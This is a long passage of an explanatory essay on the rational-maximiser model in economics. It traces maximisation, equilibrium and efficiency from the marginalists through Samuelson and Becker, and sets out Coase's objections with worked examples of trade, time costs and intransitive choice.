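# The rational maximiser in economics: the model's three assumptions and the objections of Coase and other critics

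## The three assumptions: maximisation, equilibrium and efficiency

Economics studies how people and firms use scarce resources and how their choices fit together. The standard modern model treats each person or firm as a rational maximiser, which chooses the available option that ranks highest by a single consistent measure. For a consumer that measure is called utility, and for a firm it is usually profit. Economists built the model to explain prices and markets, and have since applied it to law, politics and the family.

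In *Economic Imperialism* (1999; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2000), the Stanford economist Edward Lazear named three themes that had become fundamental to economics: individuals maximise, every theory must include an equilibrium, and economists put heavy weight on a clearly defined concept of efficiency. If people are maximising something, an economist who knows how their options have changed can predict what they will do next, even in a situation nobody has observed before. To find an equilibrium, the economist adds up the choices of many such people and looks for an outcome that nobody wants to depart from. Efficiency is a test of that outcome, and Lazear uses it mainly to raise further questions. An inefficient equilibrium usually means that some possible trade has not taken place, so the economist has to ask what is stopping it and what institution might arise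 to remedy the situation.

Lazear, an advocate of this approach, argued that these themes let economics take over subjects from the other social sciences. He also acknowledged that economists almost never give up the first theme, the assumption that people maximise something, "even if the something is unorthodox". When evidence seems to contradict individual rationality, they re-examine the evidence or revise the theory instead. This keeps the method unified, but it also makes it hard to say what evidence would count against the assumption.

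Ronald Coase (1910–2013), a British-born economist at the University of Chicago, thought his colleagues were so absorbed in analysing choice that they neglected the firms, markets and laws through which people deal with one another. He won the 1991 Nobel Prize in economics for his work on property rights and transaction costs (Nobel Foundation, *Ronald H. Coase*). Transaction costs are the costs of finding a partner, bargaining, and drawing up and enforcing a contract.

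### Preference, utility and cost

In economics, a preference is a comparison between options. In their university textbook *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) imagine a questionnaire that asks a person, for every pair of options, which one she prefers or whether she finds them equally desirable. They require her ranking to be complete, meaning that she has an answer for every pair, and transitive, meaning that if she ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, she also ranks x at least as high as z.

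A utility function attaches a number to each option so that the numbers follow the ranking: u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when she likes x at least as much as y. For a finite list it is easy to build one. Find the options she ranks lowest and give them the number 1; strike them out, find the lowest of those that remain, give them the number 2, and carry on to the top. This procedure is the core of a simple representation theorem, a proof that an agent whose preferences obey certain axioms can be described as maximising some function. (Infinite sets of options need a further condition, continuity, which roughly rules out sudden jumps in the ranking.)

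Only the order of the numbers matters, so squaring all of them or adding a million to each gives an equally good utility function. The philosopher Daniel Hausman (2023) warns in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* that utility marks a place in a ranking, although the word suggests a substance like pleasure that people seek and accumulate. On this view, the banana's higher utility records Jill's preference for it and is not her reason for choosing it.

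Her budget constraint limits what she can choose. If two goods have prices p₁ and p₂ and her income is m, she can afford any quantities x₁ and x₂ for which p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ ≤ m. Constrained maximisation means choosing the affordable bundle with the highest u(x₁, x₂). A price change moves the constraint but leaves her ranking of bundles the same, so economists can predict a change in behaviour without assuming a change in taste. Lazear illustrates this with an example from the Chicago economist Gary Becker. An hour of leisure costs a high earner more in lost wages than it costs a low earner. Even if their tastes are identical, high earners should therefore favour leisure that takes money rather than time, such as opera and yachting, while low earners should watch more television.

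The lost wage is an opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative that a choice rules out. In 1938 Coase wrote a series of articles to explain the idea to accountants. A Cato Institute article on his work recounts the argument using the example of a firm that has materials in stock. What the firm paid for them is irrelevant to its decision about how to use them, because that money is gone whatever it does. The cost of using them on one job is the most the firm could have earned by using them on another job or selling them.

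### Selfishness, consistency and calculation

Critics who call the rational maximiser unrealistic may be denying that people are selfish, that their choices are consistent, or that they calculate. Economists who use the model are committed to only one of these claims.

The maximisation assumption does not require selfishness. A mother who ranks her options by how well her children eat has a utility function like anyone else's. Kurt Rothschild (2008), in *Economic Imperialism*, an article that shares Lazear's title but rejects his conclusion, concedes that those who attack the model on moral grounds, as a portrait of an egotist, have misunderstood it. Economists often add a separate assumption about concern for others. In their model of a market, Osborne and Rubinstein suppose that nobody has any interest, "selfish or altruistic", in what anyone else ends up with. This is indifference rather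 than greed, and the efficiency of the market outcome depends on it.

The model does require consistent preferences, and people's preferences are not strictly consistent. Osborne and Rubinstein put a version of their questionnaire online, with 36 comparisons among nine holiday packages that differed in city, hotel, food and price. Of about 1,300 sets of answers, only 15% contained no violation of transitivity. The median respondent gave inconsistent answers on 6 of the 84 possible sets of three packages. A quarter of respondents contradicted themselves over three weekends in Paris, two of which differed only in the order their features were listed.

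It is less clear how much this matters. The questionnaire was long and tiring, no one had to pay for a holiday, and Osborne and Rubinstein remark that people tend to be embarrassed by their intransitivities and revise their answers when someone points them out. Hausman reports that few economists think the axioms are universally true. Some regard violations as random errors that cancel out, but experiments have found systematic violations, which need not cancel out.

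The model does not assume that people consciously calculate. Alfred Marshall, in *Principles of Economics* (1890), introduced equilibrium with the example of a boy picking blackberries to eat. The boy stops when his wish to play and his weariness of picking balance his wish for more berries. An economist can describe him as having maximised something, even though he has done no sums. The model is still demanding, however. Rothschild points out that to arrive at the best option, by whatever route, a person needs clear and stable preferences and knowledge of the alternatives and their costs and benefits. The boy meets these conditions because he is choosing between berries and play, but someone choosing a pension or a career may not.

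### Ann, Ben and the price of a nut

Ann has 8 apples and Ben has 4 nuts. Each ranks bundles by the utility function u = a × n, where a is the number of apples and n is the number of nuts. Both start with a utility of 0 because each has only one of the goods. Osborne and Rubinstein solve the general form of this case.

Let apples serve as money, and let p be the price of a nut in apples. Ann's income is her 8 apples, and her budget constraint is a + pn ≤ 8. Since more of either good is better, she spends all of it, so the apples she keeps (a) and the apples she pays for nuts (pn) add up to 8. Two numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal. Ann therefore keeps 4 apples and spends the other 4 on nuts, asking for 4/p nuts. Ben's nuts are worth 4p apples, and by the same reasoning he spends half of that on each good. He keeps 2 nuts and asks for 2p apples.

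So far this is only maximisation, and it leaves the price open. An equilibrium is a state in which no agent, given prices and what the others do, would choose differently; in a market, supply must also equal demand. At a price of 1 apple Ann wants 4 nuts and Ben wants to keep 2, which makes 6 nuts when only 4 exist. At a price of 4 apples Ann wants just 1, and a nut goes begging. The quantities match when

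4/p + 2 = 4, which gives p = 2.

A nut must cost 2 apples. The apple market must then also balance (4 + 2p = 8), because both traders spend exactly what they have. Ann trades 4 apples for 2 nuts, so both traders end with 4 apples and 2 nuts, and each one's utility rises from 0 to 4 × 2 = 8. The increase means only that both prefer what they now hold to what they held before. If u were the square of a × n, utility would rise from 0 to 64 and every choice would be the same.

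The outcome is also Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. Suppose another division of the goods suited Ann better and Ben at least as well. At the going price, Ann's new bundle would have to cost more than 8 apples, since otherwise she would have bought it already, and Ben's would have to cost at least 8. Together the two bundles would cost more than 16 apples. But the economy's 8 apples and 4 nuts, at 2 apples per nut, are worth exactly 16, so no such division exists. With slightly more care, the same argument covers any number of traders, and economists call the general result the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics.

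Pareto efficiency is a weaker condition than it sounds. If Ann owned all the apples and all the nuts, that would be Pareto efficient too, because any change would take something from her. For this reason Osborne, in a post on *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, objects to the older term "Pareto optimal" and thinks "efficient" is only a little better. He and Rubinstein write "Pareto stable", meaning that the whole group cannot agree to move to a different allocation.

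The Pareto standard is also hard to use in practice, because almost every real policy hurts someone. Economists who advise governments therefore often use a looser test, Kaldor-Hicks efficiency, which approves a change if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. Suppose Ann has 6 apples and 1 nut and Ben has 2 apples and 3 nuts, so that each has a utility of 6. A new rule moves 2 of Ben's nuts to Ann. Her utility rises to 18 and his falls to 2, so the rule is not a Pareto improvement. Yet Ann could now give Ben 2 apples and 1 nut, which would put both of them at 8, above where they began. The Kaldor-Hicks test approves the rule because that payment is possible, even if Ann keeps everything.

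### What the example leaves out

Ann and Ben both took the price as given, but two traders have little reason to do so. If Ann acts as though she likes apples more than she does, and spends only a quarter of her income on nuts, the price that balances the market drops to 1 apple per nut. She then gets the same 2 nuts for 2 apples instead of 4 and ends with a utility of 12, while Ben gets 4. The result is no longer efficient, because both would gain if Ann gave Ben one more apple for half a nut. Osborne and Rubinstein show the same kind of manipulation with another pair of traders. They think price-taking is reasonable in a large market where nobody owns much of the total, but doubtful in a small one.

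The proof of efficiency also assumes that Ann does not care what Ben does with his nuts. Osborne gives everyday examples in which people do care about what others do and no payment is made, such as an ugly house next door, a factory's smoke and the delay that each driver adds to everyone else's journey. He would have preferred to state the main result of the theory as "For almost any economy, no competitive equilibrium is Pareto stable", but could not persuade his co-author. His examples do not measure how far real markets fall short of efficiency, but his version of the result puts the burden of proof on anyone who calls a particular market efficient.

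The model also leaves out institutions. Nobody enforces the bargain between Ann and Ben, because the model assumes secure ownership and takes the first holdings as given. It also doesn't explain how they find the price. The quantities match at a price of 2, but no one in the story announces it. If the two of them haggled, they might just as well settle on 6 apples and 3 nuts for Ann and 2 apples and 1 nut for Ben, which is also efficient and better for both than no trade. There are no firms, since nobody produces anything and there is no work to organise. Coase (1988) had stories of this sort in mind when he wrote in *The Firm, the Market, and the Law* of "individuals exchanging nuts for apples on the edge of the forest". He accepted that they show why people gain from trade, but complained that they fail to explain how much people trade or which goods they trade.

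Coase's criticism touches all three assumptions. He doubted that consumers maximise utility, but found the evidence that firms pursue profit much stronger. He objected most to economists who work out an equilibrium without any institutions in it and then use the result to judge the efficiency of real arrangements. Herbert Simon, a political scientist and computing pioneer who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 1978, attacked maximisation itself, arguing that people lack the knowledge, time and computing power to find the best option. Psychologists, above all Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, challenged the assumption that preferences are consistent. Amartya Sen, the economist and philosopher who won the prize in 1998, objected to using a single ranking to represent what a person chooses, what she wants and what is good for her. His objection also applies to efficiency, because if Ann's choices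 are no guide to her welfare, a rise from 0 to 8 does not establish that the trade did her any good.

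## How maximisation became the basis of economics, and the case for it

### From marginal utility to a common method

For much of the nineteenth century, economists studied the production, distribution and consumption of wealth, and explained prices mainly by the cost of production. In *Economics: The Imperial Science?*, George Stigler (1984) remarks that they had no theory of how consumers behave. In the 1870s William Stanley Jevons in England, Carl Menger in Austria and Léon Walras in Switzerland each supplied one. These marginalists asked what one more unit of a good is worth to somebody who already has some. Diamonds cost more than water, even though people need water to live, because most people have so much water that another glass adds little. Lazear gives a similar example from hospitals. Dialysis machines save lives and orthopaedic devices only make life more comfortable, yet almost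 all hospitals buy some of both, because beyond some number another dialysis machine does less good than the first orthopaedic device.

From this came a rule for spending money well. If MU is the utility that one more unit of a good adds, a consumer has no reason to rearrange her purchases when

MU₁/p₁ = MU₂/p₂,

since the last coin then adds as much utility in one use as in the other. Ann, with 4 apples, 2 nuts and a utility of a × n, would gain 2 from another apple and 4 from another nut. A nut costs twice as much as an apple, so she stays where she is.

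The early marginalists generally thought of utility as an amount of satisfaction. Around 1900 the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto showed that the theory of demand needs only a ranking of options, and by 1907, according to Stigler, he had reduced an economic problem to goals and the obstacles to reaching them. That description also fits choices made outside markets. Philip Wicksteed, an English contemporary, applied the marginal rule to Julius Caesar, who shortened his speech to the troops but still gave one when the Nervii surprised him, because a minute of movement had become more valuable relative to a minute of rhetoric. Stigler adds that economists of the time used such cases only as illustrations and did not try to persuade military historians to adopt their approach.

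Lionel Robbins, of the London School of Economics, gave economics a definition that fitted the idea of maximisation. In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), he defined it as the science that studies human behaviour as "a relationship between ends and scarce means which have alternative uses". By this definition, a person faces an economic problem if she has several goals, too few resources to achieve them all, and resources that could serve more than one of them. These resources include time as well as money.

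Robbins himself went on to write mostly about markets. Becker took the definition literally but still found it incomplete. In *The Economic Approach to Human Behavior*, Becker (1976) points out that it defines what economists study but not how they should study it. People might cope with scarcity by following tradition or acting on impulse, and a science of scarcity could describe that behaviour.

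In a 1938 article, the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed to start from what people buy rather than from their utility. When Ann buys 4 apples and 2 nuts at a price of 2 apples per nut, she could have bought 6 apples and 1 nut for the same money, so her choice reveals that she prefers the first bundle. If she is consistent, she will never buy 6 apples and 1 nut when she can afford 4 apples and 2 nuts. Economists call this method revealed preference.

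In *Foundations of Economic Analysis* (1947) Samuelson went further and argued that problems from all over economics share one mathematical form, the maximisation of something under a constraint. From that form alone an economist can often work out how behaviour responds to a change. Take a firm that has no influence over the price of its product. It sells q₁ units when the price is p₁ and q₂ units when the price is p₂, and producing q units costs it C(q) in both cases. If it maximises profit, it cannot do better at either price by switching to the other quantity:

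p₁q₁ − C(q₁) ≥ p₁q₂ − C(q₂)

p₂q₂ − C(q₂) ≥ p₂q₁ − C(q₁)

Adding the two lines cancels the costs and leaves (p₁ − p₂)(q₁ − q₂) ≥ 0, so a higher price never leads the firm to produce less. To reach this conclusion, the economist needs to know only that costs have not changed. The conclusion could also turn out to be false when tested, as Samuelson wanted of a theorem.

### Risk, and the efficiency of competitive markets

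Samuelson's consumer knows what she will get from each choice. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern dealt with choices whose outcomes are uncertain. They proved that if a person's preferences among gambles satisfy certain axioms, she chooses as though she were maximising expected utility, the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. For example, if a prize of nothing has a utility of 0 and a prize of 100 has a utility of 1, then 40 has a utility of ½ for someone who is indifferent between 40 for certain and an even chance of 100 or nothing.

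These numbers carry more information than the ones that rank apples and nuts. Squaring Ann's earlier utilities did not change her ranking, but squaring these would lower the utility of 40 to ¼ and leave the gamble at ½, so she would now choose the gamble. An economist can still choose the zero point and the unit, as with a temperature scale.

The same book founded game theory, the analysis of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Amadae (2018), in *Economics Imperialism Reconsidered*, argues that other disciplines took game theory from economics, rather than supply and demand or marginal utility. That seems right for the study of nuclear deterrence or bargaining between a president and a legislature. It fits Becker less well, because much of his work needs only prices, incomes and a budget.

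The remaining step concerned the market as a whole. Economists had held since Marshall's time that competitive equilibrium is efficient, and in 1951 Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu published general proofs. The result is the first welfare theorem. Suppose that

- everyone takes prices as given, and every good that people care about has a market;
- nobody's consumption or production affects anyone else except through prices;
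- no consumer is ever completely satisfied, so that close to any bundle there is another that she likes better.

Then every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient.

The proof extends the argument about Ann and Ben to an economy with firms. Suppose somebody proposes a different plan for the economy, which it has the resources to carry out, and which one consumer prefers and no consumer dislikes. As before, the new bundles must together cost more at the equilibrium prices than the old ones. (The third condition matters here. If a bundle that someone liked just as well were cheaper, she could have afforded a slightly different one that she liked better than what she bought.)

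Consumers can use only what people owned at the start plus what firms add by production. The starting stock is the same under both plans, so the firms' net output must be worth more under the new one. A firm's profit is the value of its output less the value of its inputs, so at least one firm could have made a larger profit at the same prices. This contradicts the assumption that every firm was maximising profit, so no such plan exists. The proof relies on maximisation by firms as well as by consumers.

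It also assumes that an equilibrium exists. Walras had argued for this by counting equations and unknowns, but having equal numbers of each doesn't guarantee a solution. Arrow and Debreu proved it in 1954, and Lionel McKenzie published a separate proof the same year. Roughly, the proof considers a rule that raises the prices of goods in short supply and lowers the others. If demand and supply respond to prices without sudden jumps, the rule leaves at least one list of prices unchanged, and at those prices the markets balance. To rule out jumps, Arrow and Debreu had to exclude firms whose unit costs keep falling as they grow, because such a firm may switch from producing nothing to producing as much as it can. Their proof shows that balancing prices exist, but not that traders would ever find them.

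### Becker takes the method outside the market

Stigler thought that by about 1940, new PhDs from good universities had learned to use economics as a general method for analysing maximising behaviour. Becker did more than anyone to apply that method to subjects that economists had left to others.

He began with racial discrimination, in a doctoral thesis published in 1957. As Lazear explains the theory, a prejudiced employer treats the cost of a black worker as her wage plus an amount d, which measures his prejudice. Suppose white workers earn 20 an hour and equally able black workers earn 17. An employer whose d is 2 counts the black worker's cost as 19 and hires her. One whose d is 5 counts it as 22 and hires a white worker for 20, so he pays 3 an hour more because of his prejudice. If black workers are few, they can all find jobs with the least prejudiced employers, and the wage gap should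 be small. Since prejudiced employers earn less on their capital, competitors should eventually replace them and the gap should close.

The gap has not closed. Lazear concludes that economists must look for other causes, such as discrimination before people enter the labour market or prejudice among customers. The theory was definite enough to conflict with the facts, which counts in its favour. But economists kept the assumption of maximisation, as Lazear says they almost always do.

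Becker's 1968 article on crime treats the criminal as someone who weighs the gain against the expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it. If a court convicts one offender in four, a fine of 100 for damage of 100 has an expected cost of 25, so the fine would have to be 400 for its expected cost to match the damage. But a severe penalty can remove the deterrent to worse crimes, since a thief who faces execution for stealing bread has nothing further to lose by killing the policeman.

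Isaac Ehrlich used this framework in 1975 to estimate that each execution in the United States prevented seven or eight murders. The work had a hostile reception, and Stigler argues that critics demanded extraordinary rigour because the conclusion was unwelcome. The critics later received more support than he expected. In 2012 a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the research and concluded that it was uninformative about whether capital punishment raises murder rates, lowers them or has no effect. Becker's model gives a reason to expect that heavier penalties deter, but it can't show how large the effect is, and the usual alternative to the death penalty is a long prison sentence, which also deters.

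The theory of time is the clearest example of the method. Becker (1965), in *A Theory of the Allocation of Time*, treats a household as a small factory that combines goods with its own hours to produce what it wants, such as a meal or an evening at the theatre. Let a person have T hours in all, a wage of w and other income of V. Her spending on goods must equal V plus her wages. The hours she works are those left over from her other activities. Put the two facts together and she faces a single constraint:

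spending on goods + w × (hours not worked) = V + wT.

The right-hand side is the income she would have if she worked every hour, which Becker calls full income. The left-hand side is the total cost of her activities, counting both the goods each one uses and the wages she gives up to spend time on it.

This is the reasoning behind the earlier example of opera and television. Suppose a concert lasts 3 hours and costs 40, while a game lasts 6 hours and is free. If w is the hourly wage, the full price of the concert is 40 + 3w and that of the game is 6w. For someone who earns 10 an hour, the concert costs 70 and the game 60. For someone who earns 50, the concert costs 190 and the game 300. The two prices are equal at a wage of about 13.3. Above that wage, the game has the higher full price, whatever a person's tastes.

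The better-paid person also has more money and may well go to more of both, so the theory concerns the mix of activities. Unlike an explanation based on income alone, it implies that two people with equal incomes should spend their free time differently if one lives on wages and the other on dividends, because only the first gives up pay by taking time off. Becker said that this could and should be tested with household budgets, and admitted that he had attempted little systematic testing himself.

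Valuing an hour at the wage is also a problem because not everyone can sell another hour of work whenever they like. Becker allowed for this, noting that time is often worth less in the evening and at weekends, when many firms are closed. He thought this was why the liner *United States* always included a weekend in its five-day Atlantic crossing.

Becker moved furthest from the traditional subject matter of economics when he studied the family. He theorised that people marry when they expect more utility from marriage than from staying single or continuing to look. He inferred that partners would resemble each other in education, intelligence and background but would differ in wages, with high-wage men marrying low-wage women. He considered this last implication surprising but consistent with the data, once economists had adjusted for the many married women who did not work. That conclusion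 depends heavily on the adjustment, because a person without a job has no wage to observe.

### Why Becker's list has stable preferences

In 1976 Becker named the three assumptions that these studies share: maximising behaviour, market equilibrium and stable preferences. He wanted economists to use them "relentlessly and unflinchingly". Lazear's 1999 list keeps the first two but replaces stable preferences with efficiency.

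The lists differ because Becker and Lazear had different purposes. Becker was listing what an economist must assume to explain behaviour. If people's tastes may shift at any time, an economist whose prediction fails can always say that tastes have shifted, and no observation can prove him wrong. Efficiency plays no part in such a prediction. Becker treats it as something to derive, and his examples of theorems include the claim that competitive markets serve consumers better than monopolies do. Lazear was describing what sets economists apart from other social scientists, including their habit of asking whether an outcome wastes a possible gain. Yet he also relies on stable preferences when he praises Becker for explaining leisure without differences in taste.

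Becker assumes that a person's attitude to basic things such as health, prestige, sensual pleasure and envy stays constant, while her attitude to particular goods may change. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, use this distinction to explain apparent changes of taste. Someone who listens to good music usually comes to want more of it. They argue that listening builds up skill, which they call music capital, so that a later hour of listening yields more appreciation than an earlier one. Because she can produce appreciation in less time, she consumes more of it, although her underlying liking for it is the same. For heroin they reverse the argument. Each dose reduces the user's capacity for euphoria, so he needs more heroin to produce the same amount. If this reduces his demand for euphoria only slightly, he takes more heroin while getting less euphoria.

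Nobody observes music capital directly, and a sceptic may suspect that it is a changed taste under another name. Stigler and Becker answer that explanations based on prices and incomes must obey known constraints, above all that people buy less of what becomes more expensive, whereas a theorist can explain any behaviour by assuming suitable tastes. They admit that their thesis has no direct proof and ask readers to judge it by its results. They call appeals to different or unstable tastes "a convenient crutch" for economists whose analysis has stalled.

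Becker's own work doesn't fit the rule neatly. His theory of discrimination starts from a taste that is stronger in some employers than in others. In his Nobel lecture, Becker (1992) said that understanding discrimination requires widening preferences to include prejudice and hatred. According to Grossbard-Shechtman and Clague (2001), in *The Expansion and Reorientation of Economics*, he eventually gave up the assumption of stable preferences, partly through his contact with sociologists at Chicago, and treated preferences as something social life helps to form.

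### The case for the method

Defenders of maximisation argue first, as Lazear did, that it yields predictions for new situations. Becker cites Zvi Griliches's 1957 study of hybrid corn. American farmers adopted the new seed earlier in some regions than in others, and Griliches attributed this to profit, because the early regions were those where soil and weather made the hybrids pay best. An economist who assumed only that farmers follow custom would have had no reason to expect that order. The predictions are usually about the direction of a change, though, and a government setting a tax rate also needs to know its size.

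Another argument for the method is that it makes economists look harder for explanations. They may not explain a puzzle by saying that people are ignorant or that fashions have changed, and must search for a cost or constraint they had missed. Becker complains of economists who see long waits for seats at a Broadway theatre and conclude that the owner does not know how to set prices, when they might more modestly conclude that they do not yet understand his business.

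The rule against explaining behaviour by changes in taste still leaves economists a way to explain away failed predictions. When someone passes up an apparently profitable opportunity, Becker assumes that taking it would have had some cost, monetary or psychic, which outsiders may be unable to see. He concedes that this closes the system in an "almost tautological" way, and compares it to the physicist's practice of postulating unobserved uses of energy to preserve the conservation law. Unless the economist finds some independent sign of the hidden cost, it can rescue a failed prediction as easily as a hidden change of taste.

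Finally, a common method lets scholars apply results from one field to another. Workers develop skills that are useful only to their present employer, which gives both sides a reason to stay together. Lazear reports that Becker explained marriage in the same way, with children and shared years in place of skills, and that the risk of separation falls with time in both jobs and marriages. Another of his examples is a survey in which David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman found that Californians are no happier than other Americans. The psychologists thought this odd, given how pleasant most people think life in California is. Lazear did not, because if people can move freely, they will keep moving to the nicer place until high rents or some other drawback cancels its advantage for the last person to arrive. His explanation depends on equilibrium as well as maximisation, and it assumes that survey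 answers about happiness measure utility.

### What influence on other fields proves

Lazear defines economic imperialism as the extension of economics beyond its classical topics. By his "market test", it succeeds if scholars in other fields adopt economists' methods or if economists displace those scholars in studying their subjects. He finds many examples of both. For law, he cites a count by William Landes and Richard Posner in which law journals' citations to a group of economists rose from 283 in 1976–80 to 2,227 in 1986–90.

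Stigler had made the case for economics as an "imperial science" fifteen years earlier, using evidence from law, history, sociology and politics. He thought economics had expanded because its theory had become abstract enough to apply anywhere, so he expected the expansion to last. By his standard, which was stricter than Lazear's, economists succeed in a field if their analysis improves its power to explain and predict.

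His own report is mixed by that standard. He credited economists with discovering that landowners benefit most from American farm subsidies, and with explaining why farmers get more as their share of the population falls. But they could not explain why the subsidies multiplied in the 1930s and not earlier or later. He doubted that economists could yet say much about nationalism or religious piety, and admitted that the new applications had done little to solve the old problems of economics.

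The method's influence is still some evidence of its merit. Sociologists and lawyers did not want economists in their subjects, and when reluctant people adopt a tool, the most likely reason is that they find it useful. Amadae accepts that critics bear the burden of explaining how a method could spread without improving understanding. Amadae's explanation, taken from the philosopher Uskali Mäki, is that a theory may let scholars derive many conclusions about a new subject, and so fill its journals, without anyone confirming those conclusions by observation.

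Becker's approach gives a further reason for caution. He argued that intellectuals care about personal rewards as much as other people do, and that money for research on a topic, even an ill-advised one, will reliably attract proposals. If he was right, a method will spread when scholars benefit from using it. Whether they benefit because the method is true depends on how journals, universities and funders treat mistakes. Unlike a customer who buys a bad car, a scholar who adopts a bad model may not suffer for it, and may be promoted before anyone finds out.

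A theory's influence can make it look more accurate than it was. Lazear gives the example of the Black-Scholes formula for pricing options, which are contracts that give the right to buy or sell an asset at a set price. Traders came to believe the formula was correct, and their belief pushed market prices towards it, whether or not prices had followed it before. Lazear counts this as a success for economics, and in practical terms it was, but the later agreement between prices and the formula cannot show that the theory described traders correctly before they learned it.

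Grossbard-Shechtman and Clague judge that economists changed political science more than sociology, and that they brought ideas about norms and institutions back into economics. Coase expected economists to lose their advantage in these subjects once specialists in them had learned the economics they needed. Stigler saw political scientists already making their own tools, and thought it unimportant which profession ended up with the field.

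## Coase's objection to the utility maximiser, and Posner's answer

In the opening essay of *The Firm, the Market, and the Law*, Coase accepted that Becker's methods had succeeded outside economics and asked why economists' tools had proved so versatile. His answer was that price theory is at bottom an analysis of choice, which an economist can separate from whatever people are choosing. It therefore applies to law and politics as readily as to shopping. Since people are not the only animals that choose, it should also apply to the rat, the cat and the octopus, and he noted that economists had already published demand curves for animals. (In such experiments a rat pays for food or drink by pressing a lever, and the experimenter raises the price by requiring more presses.)

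Becker wanted economists to apply this approach throughout the social sciences. Coase agreed that it might revive the study of law and politics, but he thought it had harmed economics. He wrote that it left economists with "consumers without humanity, firms without organization, and even exchange without markets". If a consumer is only a consistent set of preferences, economists have no reason to study consumers. The approach likewise treats a firm as only a cost curve and a demand curve, a description Coase took from the economist Martin Slater.

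### Utility and the ether

Coase called utility "a nonexistent entity" and suspected that it played much the same role as ether in the old physics. Nineteenth-century physicists assumed that light waves must travel through a medium, which they called ether, as sound travels through air. They failed to detect it, and after Einstein's work of 1905 they no longer needed it.

The comparison fits the early marginalists, who thought of utility as an amount of satisfaction. It fits modern theory less well, because economists since Pareto have needed only a ranking of options.

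But the modern definition makes another of Coase's complaints more serious. In *Economics and Contiguous Disciplines*, Coase (1977) had already called utility theory largely sterile. He argued that we learn nothing about people's purposes, or why they act as they do, by saying that they maximise utility. Hausman's remark about Jill and the banana makes the same point. A bare ranking may be enough if the theory is meant only to predict how purchases respond to prices, but it can't explain why anybody wants the goods.

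Coase also thought the assumption was untrue. He wrote that the rational utility maximiser bears no resemblance to the man on the Clapham bus, the English lawyer's stock example of an ordinary person. He saw no reason to think that most people maximise anything, "unless it be unhappiness, and even this with incomplete success". He quoted Frank Knight, an older Chicago economist, who had observed that people put as much ingenuity into getting into trouble as into getting out of it, and that a man with nothing to worry about falls in love or hunts lions.

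Knight's remark is evidence against the belief that people mainly want comfort, but it is compatible with the maximising model, because a lion hunter may still rank his options consistently. To contradict the model, Coase needed evidence that people's choices are inconsistent, and he gave none here.

### The dangerous road

Coase argued that economists could manage without assuming that people maximise utility. For groups of people, in almost all circumstances, a higher relative price for anything reduces the amount demanded. Economists call this the law of demand, and Coase applied it to price in the widest sense, including danger as well as money.

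In Coase's example, people cross a dangerous road to reach a restaurant. Whether or not this is rational, fewer will cross as the road becomes more dangerous. Fewer will also walk through the traffic if there is a pedestrian bridge, and more will if the restaurant gets better. An economist can predict all three changes without knowing anybody's reasons. Coase admitted that price theory cannot explain why anyone would risk his life for a sandwich, but it does predict that he will go without one if the risk rises far enough.

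The law of demand describes groups, so it allows for an occasional pedestrian who enjoys dodging cars. Becker, who defended the rational-maximiser model, had shown in 1962 that demand can fall as price rises even when consumers are irrational, which supported Coase on this point.

Coase also kept more of the standard theory than his jokes suggest. The danger of the road is part of the full price of a meal, as lost wages are for a concert in Becker's theory of time. Coase treated punishment as the price of crime, and said that an economist would not debate whether heavier punishment reduces crime, only by how much. He called the logic of choice widely applicable, and said that his own essays used existing theory rather than rejecting it. He accepted that producers aim at profit, and saw much better evidence for this than for the claim that people maximise utility. That seems reasonable, since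 profit, unlike utility, is measured. Becker and Stigler both read the essay before publication, and Coase thanked them for their suggestions, though he admitted taking fewer than they would have liked.

However, some results in economics depend on maximisation and cannot be derived from the law of demand alone. The proof that competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient requires Ann to have bought the bundle she likes best among those she can afford. The proof fails if we know only that she buys fewer nuts when nuts cost more. Game theory has the same difficulty, because an economist must know each person's preferred response to the other to predict how two people will bargain.

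### A vote among desires

Coase challenged consistency in an essay on Duncan Black, a Scottish economist who developed a theory of voting in committees. Black, a former colleague of Coase's, recalled in *The Theory of Committees and Elections* (1987, first published in 1958) that discussion with Coase at a very early stage had helped him find the theory's general lines. Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2013) reprints the passage in which Coase applied the theory to a single person. He suggested that an individual's choice is "determined by a kind of voting system", so we should not be surprised if her preferences are intransitive or even cyclical.

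Coase proposed genes as the voters, but desires make an easier example. A woman is choosing between pie, fish and soup for lunch. She wants something tasty, healthy and cheap, and each of these desires ranks the dishes differently:

| Desire | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | Pie | Fish | Soup |
| Health | Fish | Soup | Pie |
| Economy | Soup | Pie | Fish |

Suppose she compares two dishes at a time and picks the one that better satisfies more of her desires. Pie beats fish on taste and economy, fish beats soup on taste and health, and soup beats pie on health and economy. Her ranking by each desire is consistent, yet overall she prefers pie to fish, fish to soup and soup to pie. No utility function can describe these preferences, because it would have to assign pie a higher number than fish, fish a higher number than soup, and soup a higher number than pie.

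If all three dishes are on the menu, her lunch depends on the order in which she considers them. If she first compares pie and fish, pie wins and then loses to soup. If she first compares fish and soup, fish wins and then loses to pie. She always chooses the dish she considers last. So she can order different lunches on different days even though her desires and the menu stay the same, and an economist who saw only her orders might conclude that her tastes had changed.

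She can still obey the law of demand. If the price of soup rises until soup costs more than pie but less than fish, pie ranks first on economy, soup second and fish third. Pie now beats both other dishes, so she orders it whatever she considers first, and she no longer buys soup. Price theory, as Coase understood it, still holds without a utility function.

The cycle arises because she counts her desires and ignores their strength. If she scored each dish for taste, health and economy and added the scores, the totals would rank the dishes consistently and would be a utility function. Coase identified a way in which inconsistency could arise, but he did not show that it does, or explain why the process inside a person should resemble counting votes more than adding scores.

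Osborne and Rubinstein's holiday questionnaire gives Coase's suggestion some support. People could easily produce the contradictions the questionnaire found by choosing the package that wins on more features, though they could also do so by being tired or careless. Coase recognised that his suggestion would require economists to give up the rational utility maximiser, and said he would welcome the change.

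### Adam Smith and the hunting band

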